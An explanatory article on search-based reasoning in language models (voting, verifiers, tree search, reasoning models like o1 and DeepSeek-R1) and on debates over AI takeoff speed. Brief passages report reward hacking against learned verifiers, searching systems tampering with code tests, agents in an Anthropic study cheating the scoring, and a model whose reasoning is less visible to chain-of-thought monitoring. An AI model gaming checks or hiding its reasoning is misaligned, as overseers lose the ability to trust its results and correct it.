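# Search-based reasoning in language models and the speed and danger of AI progress

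## What is search in a language model, and what does takeoff speed mean?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Search-based reasoning methods let such a model generate and compare several possible steps, plans or answers before settling on one. Since 2023, some researchers have expected search to cause a jump in AI progress and make advanced systems more dangerous, while others have expected rising costs and poor returns to limit the gains. The dispute became less hypothetical in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely known "reasoning model". OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Through this training, o1 learned to write out long stretches of working before answering.

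### One token at a time

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. To produce the next token, the model runs the text so far through a network with a fixed number of layers, arrives at a probability for every token it knows, and picks one. That token joins the text and the process starts again. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product with one factor per token:

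p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

This procedure never revises an earlier token. Because the number of layers is fixed, a pass that completes "good morning" takes about as much computation as one that gives the result of a long sum. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* gives the example of a word problem about apples that reduces to ((5+6−3−3−1)/2+3+7)/3+4 = 8. 5 + 6 = 11 appears thousands of times in a model's training text, but the whole calculation probably never does, so the model is likely to get it wrong in a single step. If it writes down the intermediate results, each step is easy, and each token it writes adds another pass through the network.

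This written working is called the chain of thought. A model that writes a thousand tokens of it makes roughly a thousand passes at the problem. Inference compute (many papers use the term "test-time compute") is the computation used to run a trained model on a task, and every kind of search uses more of it. Search usually leaves the model itself unchanged. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates such methods from those that change the model's internal state while it is in use.

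As of 2026, the work per token is not necessarily fixed, because a network can send the same text through some of its layers several times before it writes anything. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to do something similar. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* describes a technique that raised the model's performance while revealing less of its "thinking". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, contrasts Astra with existing frontier models, which write their ideas down in English.

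### Four ways to search a small puzzle

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through an example of a game called Countdown, in which the goal is to make 10 from the numbers 2, 3 and 5, using each exactly once, with the four operations of arithmetic. The tempting first move is 2 × 5, which makes 10 immediately but leaves the 3 unused.

With three starting numbers, there are three pairs to choose from and four operations, which makes twelve possible first moves. Each leaves two numbers that can be combined in four ways, for a total of 48 paths. Four starting numbers give 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths, the figure in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), and five give 46,080. Researchers like these puzzles because anyone can check an answer in seconds, while a bad first move can make the target impossible to reach. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues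 (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the Game of 24, the version with four numbers and a target of 24. About 60% of its written attempts had already failed after the first step, about three words in.

The simplest remedy is to ask the model the same question many times. Models pick tokens with some randomness, so a hundred attempts produce a range of answers, and a program can return the most common one. Voting works when the correct attempts agree and the wrong ones give different answers. It did not work well on a hundred fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles, where a single chain of thought solved 4% and a vote over a hundred chains solved 9%. At least one of the hundred attempts was correct for 49% of the puzzles, so the vote often missed a correct answer that the model had produced.

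A verifier picks out right answers by judging each candidate. It can be a few lines of code for a number puzzle, a test suite for a program, a proof checker for a theorem, or another model when no more reliable check exists. Understanding AI describes an early OpenAI experiment in which one model wrote 100 solutions to a school mathematics problem and a second model rated each one. A small generator with a small verifier did about as well as a generator thirty times the size working alone. Some verifiers grade each step instead of the finished answer, which catches errors earlier but costs more to set up; OpenAI hired people to give feedback on 800,000 individual steps. Learned verifiers are also much more prone than proof checkers to reward hacking, in which a model that trains against the verifier for long enough finds answers that it rates highly but that aren't right.

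A search can also compare unfinished attempts instead of finished ones, which turns the puzzle into an explicit tree. A program outside the model keeps a record of positions, such as "3 and 10 left" or "5 and 5 left". It prompts the model to propose moves from a position and then to rate where each move leads, discards the hopeless positions and continues from the best. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate positions as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" and kept the five best at every step, a procedure called breadth-first search. This solved 74% of the puzzles, and keeping only the best position still solved 45%. Depth-first search, which they used for crosswords, follows one promising branch to its end and returns to the last fork if it fails. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the Game of 24 search involves about 70 positions per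 puzzle and four model calls for each, or about 280 calls, compared with one for a plain answer.

Monte Carlo tree search is the best-known tree method because it was used in AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The search picks a move, plays on to an end, scores the result, and passes that score back to every position along the way. It repeats this many times, favouring moves that have scored well but occasionally trying neglected ones. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) applied it to the Game of 24, with a score of 1 for a valid route to 24 and −1 for anything else. In the puzzle with 2, 3 and 5, every line that opens with 2 × 5 scores −1. Eventually a line that opens with 2 + 3 continues to 5 + 5 and scores 1, and the search then tries that opening more often. AlphaGo guided its search with two trained networks, one that suggested moves and one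 that estimated how good a position was.

A model can also do all of that bookkeeping inside a single text if it writes down its dead ends. For the small puzzle, the text would read roughly like this: try 2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10; 13 is wrong, 7 is wrong, go back; try 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6; 11 is wrong, 1 is wrong, go back; try 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5; 5 + 5 = 10, done. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 searches written this way, only 57% of which reached a solution. It solved 51% of new puzzles, while the same kind of model trained only on correct solutions without dead ends solved 26%. Training on searches that recover from mistakes evidently helped more than training on a larger number of correct solutions.

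A search written out as a single text can be too long for the model, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). In that experiment, the window held 4,096 tokens, but a written-out search with five starting numbers can run to 60,000.

Parallel agents ease the problem. An agent here is a running copy of a model with its own text and its own part of the job. One copy could take the opening 2 × 5, another 2 × 3 and another 2 + 3. If two find no solution and the third does, the copy that started them doesn't have to read the failed attempts. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to divide up four-number puzzles like this one and to decide when to do so. It solved 83% of them, compared with 60% for a single backtracking chain with the same 4,096-token window. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) distinguishes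 this approach from voting, in which copies work separately and are combined only when their answers are counted. These threads split and rejoin during the work.

### What the reasoning models turned out to do

In 2023 many people expected language models to reason by tree search. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg said in an interview that October that "to get real creativity you need to search through spaces of possibilities", and pointed to AlphaGo. A month later, news leaked of an OpenAI project called Q*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, took it for an attempt at planning. In "The Q* hypothesis", Lambert (2023) guessed more specifically that it searched a tree of reasoning steps, with a verifier scoring each one.

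o1 looked plainer than that. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, to break hard steps into simpler ones, and to try another approach when the current one fails, all within its chain of thought. Lambert then reversed his guess. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* makes the case that o1 is one long chain of thought, trained on problems with checkable answers, with no tree either in training or in use. *o1 a technical primer* calls this implicit search and quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, on how the behaviour came about: the team was still planning how to get the model to do these things when it began "figuring [it] out on its own".

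These were inferences, since OpenAI had not published how its system worked, and a commenter on the primer warned against reading too much into a marketing post. Firmer evidence came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full account of its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek did not show an early version how to reason, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for keeping to a simple format. During training, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to return to earlier steps and look for alternatives, often using the word "wait".

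DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search but stopped using it for training, because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game can and the company could not train a model to judge unfinished reasoning well enough. It added that this failure does not prove that the approach cannot work. OpenAI may have found the simpler route early. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates the company's first convincing results with models that form their own chains of thought to mid-2023, some months before the guesses about Q*.

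Models that reason in long chains can also use the other methods. On AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned verifier ranked 1,000 attempts. Companies now sell parallel work as a premium feature. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) says that Google's model explores several hypotheses at the same time. In October 2026 OpenAI began letting some ChatGPT Pro subscribers send one request to several agents at once, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users*. The companies do not explain in detail how these systems combine their results.

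### Takeoff and timelines

Whether search could make AI progress jump is a question about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are about when human-level AI will arrive. Someone can consistently expect a sudden takeoff next year or a gradual one that begins in 2150.

The older terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff blur the shape of the curve with its date, because "slow" sounds like "late". *For every choice of AGI difficulty*, a forum post, proposes "gradual" and "sudden" instead, which describe only the shape. It also argues that, for a given difficulty of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, a gradual takeoff would bring it sooner, though several readers objected that this needs further assumptions.

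A "slow", or gradual, takeoff would still mean faster growth than any large economy has known. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. For example, the takeoff would be gradual if output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and again during 2035, but sudden if it doubled during 2035 with no four-year doubling beforehand. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. One of the post's readers notes that the American economy took 23 years to double most recently, which is about 3% a year.

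Output is a convenient measure of takeoff speed, but perhaps a poor one for search. Companies need time to put a new ability to use, so a laboratory could progress very quickly while output barely changed. The post therefore offers the same test with AI capabilities in place of output. This fits search better, but it requires a measure of capability that can meaningfully double. A jump in one exam score when a new method appears would not show whether takeoff is fast on either measure, because it could be a one-time gain after which progress continues at its old pace.

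### More dangerous in what sense?

People who say that search makes AI more dangerous may mean different things. Some may be making a claim about timelines, that search could bring dangerous abilities sooner. For example, search might enable AI to break into a well-defended computer network in 2027 instead of 2030, leaving less time to prepare.

Search might also give defenders less warning. They would like to see clumsy versions of an attack before they face a good one, but they would have little to learn from if extra inference compute took a model from harmless to dangerous in a few months. This is a concern about sudden takeoff, and it can conflict with the concern that search brings dangerous capabilities sooner. Suppose an attack first works in 2027 as an expensive search that only a few laboratories can afford, and becomes cheap only in 2029. Search has made the attack possible earlier,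 but defenders have two years to prepare before it becomes cheap.

The remaining claim is that, of two equally able systems, the one that searches behaves worse, regardless of when they are built. A program that weighs a thousand plans may find one that scores well for a bad reason, such as tampering with the tests for its code, which a system that answers immediately would never have produced. It could equally detect, while weighing later plans, that an earlier one broke an instruction.

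## Why did people expect search to make language models suddenly more capable?

In Go, chess and poker, programs with good intuition became far stronger once they could also search. The language models of 2023 had very good intuition about text but hardly searched. Making a better model usually takes months of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. If developers could add search to an existing model instead, its ability might rise within weeks. Planning also seems useful for almost any difficult task, so the gain might spread from puzzles to software, science and business. The expectation of a jump depends on all of these claims, and some have held up better than others.

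### What search did for game programs

The clearest measurement of what search adds comes from AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave several programs five seconds per move and rated them on the Elo scale, which is also used for chess players. They also tested AlphaGo Zero's neural network without search, having it play the move it gave the highest probability without looking ahead. The network scored 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search.

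Under the standard Elo formula, a player who leads by d points is expected to win 10^(d/400) games for each loss. A 200-point lead means about three wins in four games, and the 2,130 points that search added mean about 211,000 wins for each loss. Nobody could check that ratio by playing, and the formula is least reliable for such lopsided pairings, so comparisons with other programs are more informative. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144, so the network without search should have won between three and four games in ten against it. The network should have won about one game in fifty against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. With search, the program played AlphaGo Lee in an actual match and won 100–0.

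Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had seen something similar in poker. According to *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), an annual competition between university laboratories' poker programs turned into a contest to build bigger models. In 2015 Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four leading professionals to 80,000 hands. Its program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet). Brown's next program, Libratus, used much more computation to work out its play during each hand, and in 2017 it became the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold 'em. Search evidently helped even in games like poker, where some information is hidden from the players, unlike in Go.

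McLaughlin's 2024 essay *AI Search* used an example from chess to suggest that letting language models think for longer might "upend Scaling Laws", the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and training compute. It also suggested that AI research could be automated years before the giant computing clusters planned for 2030. McLaughlin had worked on Leela Chess Zero, a program that taught itself chess and beat the long-dominant Stockfish in 2019. The team had found that larger networks judged positions better, so it trained its largest network yet for the next championship. Leela lost to Stockfish, whose developers had written its chess knowledge by hand. McLaughlin thought it lost because "Stockfish had better search". But Leela also searched, so the match compared a better search with a worse one and is weaker evidence of what happens when a model with no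 search gains it.

All of these games also have exact rules and a definite result. AlphaGo Zero could run 1,600 simulations of how a game might continue in about 0.4 seconds, because the rules determine the position after each move. A language model planning a company's marketing has no such simulator and no rule for deciding which plan won.

### What AlphaGo Zero meant for takeoff

AlphaGo Zero revived an older argument about sudden takeoff. In 2008, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system could "foom", meaning improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought no laboratory would get far ahead, because AI would depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies.

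In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI can become much more capable suddenly. Its designers had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and ended up with a stronger player. The program was simpler than its predecessors, and a single laboratory had built it without relying on a market of component suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than professionals, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky had previously relied mostly on self-improvement to argue for a sudden takeoff, but now thought that something like a takeoff could happen without self-improvement. He accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

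Hanson replied that computer science already had plenty of simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that these had not brought general intelligence close. Most real software combines many such tools, and managing the resulting complexity is most of the work. AlphaGo Zero added one more tool, and Hanson saw little in that to suggest that whoever found the last missing tool would overtake everyone else.

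Later events support Hanson and Yudkowsky on different points. DeepSeek's failure to make Monte Carlo tree search work for its reasoning model suggests that AlphaGo Zero's method was more specialised than its admirers hoped, as Hanson would have expected. But a language model is one fairly simple design that can write code, summarise case law and answer chemistry questions, which looks more like Yudkowsky's picture than like a collection of separate tools. Search has not so far put one laboratory far ahead of the others. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 after only four months, and Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the notes to a 2025 interview with Brown, says that DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and the American company Anthropic all followed o1 "shortly after".

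### The Q* reports

In February 2023, well before the subject became popular, Brown was pointing out how little language models searched. Brown told Imbue (2023) that researchers were scaling up training and model size while "the inference cost is still fixed". Brown later estimated that answering a question with ChatGPT cost less than a cent, and a deep question cost little more than a shallow one of the same length.

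Specialists knew that this left something unused. A commenter on *Possible OpenAI’s Q* breakthrough and DeepMind’s AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, a forum post from November 2023, called it "hilariously stupid-bad" to prompt a model and just take the most likely token each time. The commenter added that people had been trying to do better for years, but the published results had been an "incremental grind". People lacked a method that worked, and that month many of them came to believe that OpenAI had found one.

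OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Five days later Reuters reported that, before the dismissal, several researchers had warned the board about a discovery, known as Q*, that could threaten humanity. The report relied on two anonymous sources, according to Hetzner (2023) in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. The sources said that Q* had solved mathematics problems at the level of grade-school pupils. This was notable, even though calculators had done harder sums for decades, because a language model might have learned to reason its way to correct answers. One of the sources said the result had made researchers very optimistic about the method's potential.

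OpenAI confirmed very little. It declined to comment to Reuters, although one source said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. A company spokesperson then told The Verge that Murati had only told employees what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy. The day before his dismissal, Altman had said at a summit that OpenAI had pushed forward "the frontier of discovery" within the previous couple of weeks. Many people took this as a reference to Q*, though he had not named it.

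The evidence that Q* led to the dismissal was weaker still. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had backed the dismissal but regretted it within days. As commenters on the forum post pointed out, that would be odd behaviour for someone who believed Altman was about to mishandle a dangerous breakthrough. The rumour was probably based on some real result, since by Pachocki's account OpenAI had convincing work on chains of thought by then. The public doesn't know whether that work was Q*.

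People used AlphaGo to guess at the missing details. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already described the company's forthcoming Gemini model as "combining some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. The forum post describes this as Monte Carlo tree search over chains of thought, though the quotation mentions neither. It also quotes a prediction that OpenAI had solved planning for small models and that a larger version could plan towards "increasingly abstract goals".

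Lambert guessed at a similar method but thought it "much smaller of a leap than people believe". He attributed the excitement to its resemblance to the self-play and look-ahead that had made AlphaGo famous. He also suggested that OpenAI might simply be using the "vast computing resources" in the Reuters report to have AI models, instead of people, grade each step of a very large number of solutions.

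### Unused ability in existing models

The most detailed argument for a jump came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of the series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4 had a large "overhang", an ability it nearly had but could not yet use. It could think coherently for a few hundred tokens, or a few minutes of work for a person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute. Tens of thousands of tokens would equal half a working day, and millions would equal several months. Even a clever scientist would discover very little with only five minutes to spend on each problem.

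Aschenbrenner estimated the size of the overhang using a result about the board game Hex. Jones (2021) had found that about 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference compute (16 times as much) could make up for one order of magnitude less training compute. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions is an increase of four orders of magnitude. At the Hex rate, this would be equivalent to a little over three orders of magnitude more pre-training compute (4 ÷ 1.2), which is very roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A gain of that size without a new round of pre-training would certainly count as a jump.

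Aschenbrenner presented this only as what would follow "if a similar relationship held", and there is no strong reason to expect a rate from Hex to hold for language over four orders of magnitude. Other published rates are very different. Latent Space treats it as well understood that one unit of inference compute is worth 1,000 to 10,000 units of model size. At that rate, search would replace far more than it uses, while in Hex it uses slightly more compute than it replaces. The value of an extra unit of inference compute probably depends on the task and on how much the model already searches. If so, no single rate is enough to estimate the size of the overhang.

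People had better evidence that existing models could do more than they usually did. GPT-4 solved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench, a collection of real software problems, but 14–23% when it worked inside Devin, a system that let it plan, run code and try again. On tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and the best later setup scored nearly 40%. These are large gains from one pre-trained model, but they combine the effects of search, tools and extra training, so they can't show how much search alone contributed.

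Aschenbrenner expected that teaching a model to check its work, make plans and compare solutions would take some further training, perhaps "a small amount of RL". That was a good description of o1 three months before its release. The strongest form of search therefore required a company to train the model further, though without repeating the pre-training, whereas voting can be used with a finished model as it is.

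Search also needed a good enough model. Reasoning of this kind "could only have happened after GPT4", according to Latent Space. This may be because errors compound over many steps. Suppose a problem takes fifty steps and the model can't detect its own mistakes. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Longer thinking therefore adds almost nothing below some level of reliability, but it can help a moderately better model a great deal. This weakens the idea that every existing model had a large reserve of ability, but it gives another reason to expect sudden gains, because an ordinary improvement in the underlying model could make long searches worthwhile for the first time.

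Aschenbrenner turned out to be right that longer thinking would matter. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* credits much of the progress since GPT-3.5 to such improvements, "now especially chain-of-thought". Aschenbrenner had said that they might not be enough, leaving the world with expert chatbots instead of expert colleagues.

### Does planning help with everything?

People hoped that search would help with all kinds of tasks, which would matter much more than a jump in just one. This hope came partly from everyday experience, since people do most difficult things better when they stop to think. In interviews, Brown explains this idea using the distinction between System 1, fast intuition, and System 2, slow deliberation, terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized.

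Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Noam Brown*, however, quotes Brown as saying that some questions "don't really benefit from System 2", or deliberate thinking. Someone who has never learned the capital of Bhutan can't work it out by thinking harder. Lambert made the related point that people mostly use language models for repetitive work, which lacks the almost unlimited room for improvement that Go offers. A meeting summary, for example, can only be improved so much.

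Search also needs a verifier, and finding one is often the hard part outside mathematics and programming. There is some evidence that the gains extend to other domains anyway. Brown's 2025 interview includes a segment on Deep Research, an OpenAI product that reads web pages for many minutes and then writes a report. The outline published by Latent Space calls it an "existence proof" for domains where nobody can verify the answer. No program can certify that a report on the Danish furniture industry is correct, but readers can still prefer one report to another. An existence proof doesn't show how large the gain is, though, and a plausible mistake is much more likely to get past a reader than past a proof checker.

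### The case that imitators level off

Some people expected a jump, while others argued that language models would improve more slowly as they approached human ability. Better training makes a model imitate human writing more accurately, but a model that perfectly imitates a mediocre chemist is no better at chemistry than that chemist. On this view, the rapid progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 brought models closer to the level of the people who wrote the training text, and nobody should expect the trend to continue far beyond that level.

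*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a forum post from November 2023, makes the argument using IQ as a loose label for ability. The internet contains a great deal of text by people with IQs around 100, a little by people around 160, and none by anyone at 1,000. With generous extrapolation from this text, a model might imitate someone at 240. To go further, it would need new training text written at that level, which only the model itself could produce.

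The post then estimates what this would cost. Suppose that each new generation is to be k times as capable and needs a network k times as large. By the usual scaling laws, a network k times as large needs k times as much text to learn from. Each piece of that text also costs k times as much to write, because a larger model is writing it. The total cost therefore grows by

k × k = k²

With k = 2.4, the step from 100 to 240, each generation needs 5.76 times as much computation as the one before. If the available computing power also grows by a factor of k, each generation still takes k times as long. If the first generation took one year, the second would take 2.4 years and the third almost six. Progress would continue but slow down.

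In the post, the author concedes that this result depends on how fast computing power grows between generations, and that they picked a rate that made the result interesting. Some readers objected that the world determines much of what people write in the training text, so a model that could predict the results section of a physics paper would need to understand physics, perhaps better than the physicists. Another objection was that AI could transform the world without exceeding human intelligence. Copies of a human-level researcher, running much faster than a person and sharing everything they learned, might do decades of work in months and find a better design for AI. The author agreed that this would be transformative, and doubted only that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

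Search gets around part of the argument, because the ceiling applies most directly to what a model produces in a single attempt. A person's considered answer is usually better than their first reaction. If a model's first reaction is already as good as an expert's, comparing and correcting a thousand of its reactions could produce an answer better than any expert's. A cautious version puts the new limit at what a large group of people could achieve working slowly and carefully, which is still far above what one person does in an afternoon.

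Research on Go had already shown both the limit of imitating human experts and a way past it. Silver and colleagues warned that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on a system that learns from it. They compared a self-taught network with one trained to predict human experts' moves. The second network predicted those moves more accurately, but the self-taught player beat it after less than 24 hours of training. Aschenbrenner drew the same lesson for language models, arguing that imitation gives them a foundation but that going beyond human level requires some equivalent of AlphaGo's games against itself. The optimists and the sceptics therefore disagreed less about imitation than about whether there would be such an equivalent for language models outside games.

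The reports about Q* prompted a postscript to *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*. It argues that computers can check answers quickly and with little computation in mathematics, simulated physical tasks and perhaps programming, so a model could generate its own training material in these areas and go far beyond human level. It says this probably would not extend to everything an intelligence explosion would need, and predicts superhuman AI mathematicians long before comparable scientists. The postscript has proved more accurate than the original post, since the clearest gains of o1 and its successors have been in mathematics and code.

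Some research has also turned out to be exempt. In 2026 Anthropic gave nine AI agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to train a stronger one. A score of 0 means the stronger model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

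That comparison favours the agents somewhat, since the people were adjusting known methods and had fewer working hours. The agents also found unexpected ways to cheat the scoring. Even so, they did much better than their human colleagues on a question from current research, which is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling at human level. This was possible because the agents could check an automatic score as often as they liked. They can't get such frequent feedback in biology when it takes three months to learn whether a treatment worked, and more thinking between experiments doesn't shorten the wait.

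## How much ability does extra search buy, and where does it stop?

Anthropic's nine agents succeeded partly through repeated attempts, and a short formula describes what these add in the simplest case. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and no attempt influences the next. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

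1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, a hundred attempts have only a 0.01% chance. A million attempts raise it to 63%, and three million to 95%.

This kind of search therefore helps most with problems a model can already solve occasionally. Ten attempts add the most when p is about 23%, raising the chance of success by 70 percentage points. They add less than one point when p is 0.1%. When p is 90%, they add ten points because there is little left to gain.

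### From one problem to a whole test

Problems on a test vary widely in difficulty, so p, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, varies too. If as many problems have a p between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on down, then each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly the same number of additional problems.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown (not OpenAI's Noam Brown), Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found roughly this pattern in language models. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt each. With five attempts per fault, the DeepSeek model also fixed more than GPT-4o or Anthropic's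 Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, for less than a third of the price.

The gains depended on what the model could already do. Google's small Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems to solving 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of them with the same number of attempts.

An often-cited 2024 study by Snell and colleagues similarly found that longer thinking could improve a model more than extra parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). All of this work came before reasoning models were common.

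### When the verifier makes mistakes

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if there is no way to tell which one. On a set of mathematics problems without an automatic check, Brown and colleagues raised a small model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4% by increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000. When they chose the final answer by a vote or with a learned verifier, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting stops improving once it has settled on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

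A verifier that makes mistakes also sets a limit, which is easy to calculate. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, its false-acceptance rate. A share p of all attempts is right and passes, while a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes anyway. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.1% and f = 1%, about 9% of the answers that pass are right. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones would pass. A larger search is more likely to find an answer that passes, but that answer is no more likely to be right, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

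Real verifiers can be much worse than this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects measured error rates for several. One, a language model, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A specialised verifier accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If a model is right 10% of the time, 22% of the answers accepted by the first verifier would be right, compared with 77% for the second. This comparison is rough because the two verifiers were measured on different sets of answers. Accepting wrong answers is the more serious error because it ruins the result, while rejecting right ones mostly means that more attempts are needed.

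Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that repeated attempts at a programming task help less when the verifier accepts faulty programs. As the verifier, they used the short test suites that come with a set of simple tasks, then ran the accepted programs through far more thorough tests. One program was supposed to pick the positive numbers out of a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the short tests because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more faulty programs that passed the short tests, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

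The accepted programs also became less reliable as the search went on. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving hard ones on which they were more likely to produce a wrong program that passed the tests than a correct one. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best policy was to stop after five attempts or fewer. However, much of the effect came from tasks with particularly poor tests, and for some models the best number of attempts was much higher when wrong programs did little harm. This limit applies to search with bad tests, which people can improve.

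### How much training can search replace?

Developers can also make a model more capable by training it more, so the value of search depends partly on how much training it can replace. The cleanest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied the game Hex and is the source of the exchange rate between training and search that Aschenbrenner used. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose it because its rules are simple and its board can be any size.

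Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The largest networks were hundreds of times wider than the smallest, and Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played one another, 1,024 games per pair, and the best of them also played a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. Jones then varied the number of positions the programs searched before each move from one to 512.

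On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in inference compute, so a program with a hundredth of the training compute would need about 225 times the search to play equally well. This trade-off holds only over a limited range, because a program can't search fewer than one position and because each network's strength followed an S-curve as search increased, eventually flattening.

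Jones had thought of inference compute as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that training has to prepare a network for every position that might come up, while search only has to deal with the one on the board. According to Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, one pass through GPT-3 takes about a trillionth of the compute used to train it. Someone with a single important question can therefore multiply the inference compute by 15, or by a million, for far less than the price of a new model, but a company that answers questions for hundreds of millions of people can't.

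In 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used results like Jones's to estimate how much extra computation when a model is used can replace computation in training for other kinds of tasks.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need particular facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
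| Step-by-step reasoning, and tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Leaving aside better algorithms, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about a 100-fold increase in training compute. The last row would equal up to two such steps, but Epoch AI had low confidence in it and had seen evidence for it only in programming and formal proofs. The estimate extended a curve to twice the range of the data, and on an easier mathematics test, more attempts had already stopped helping.

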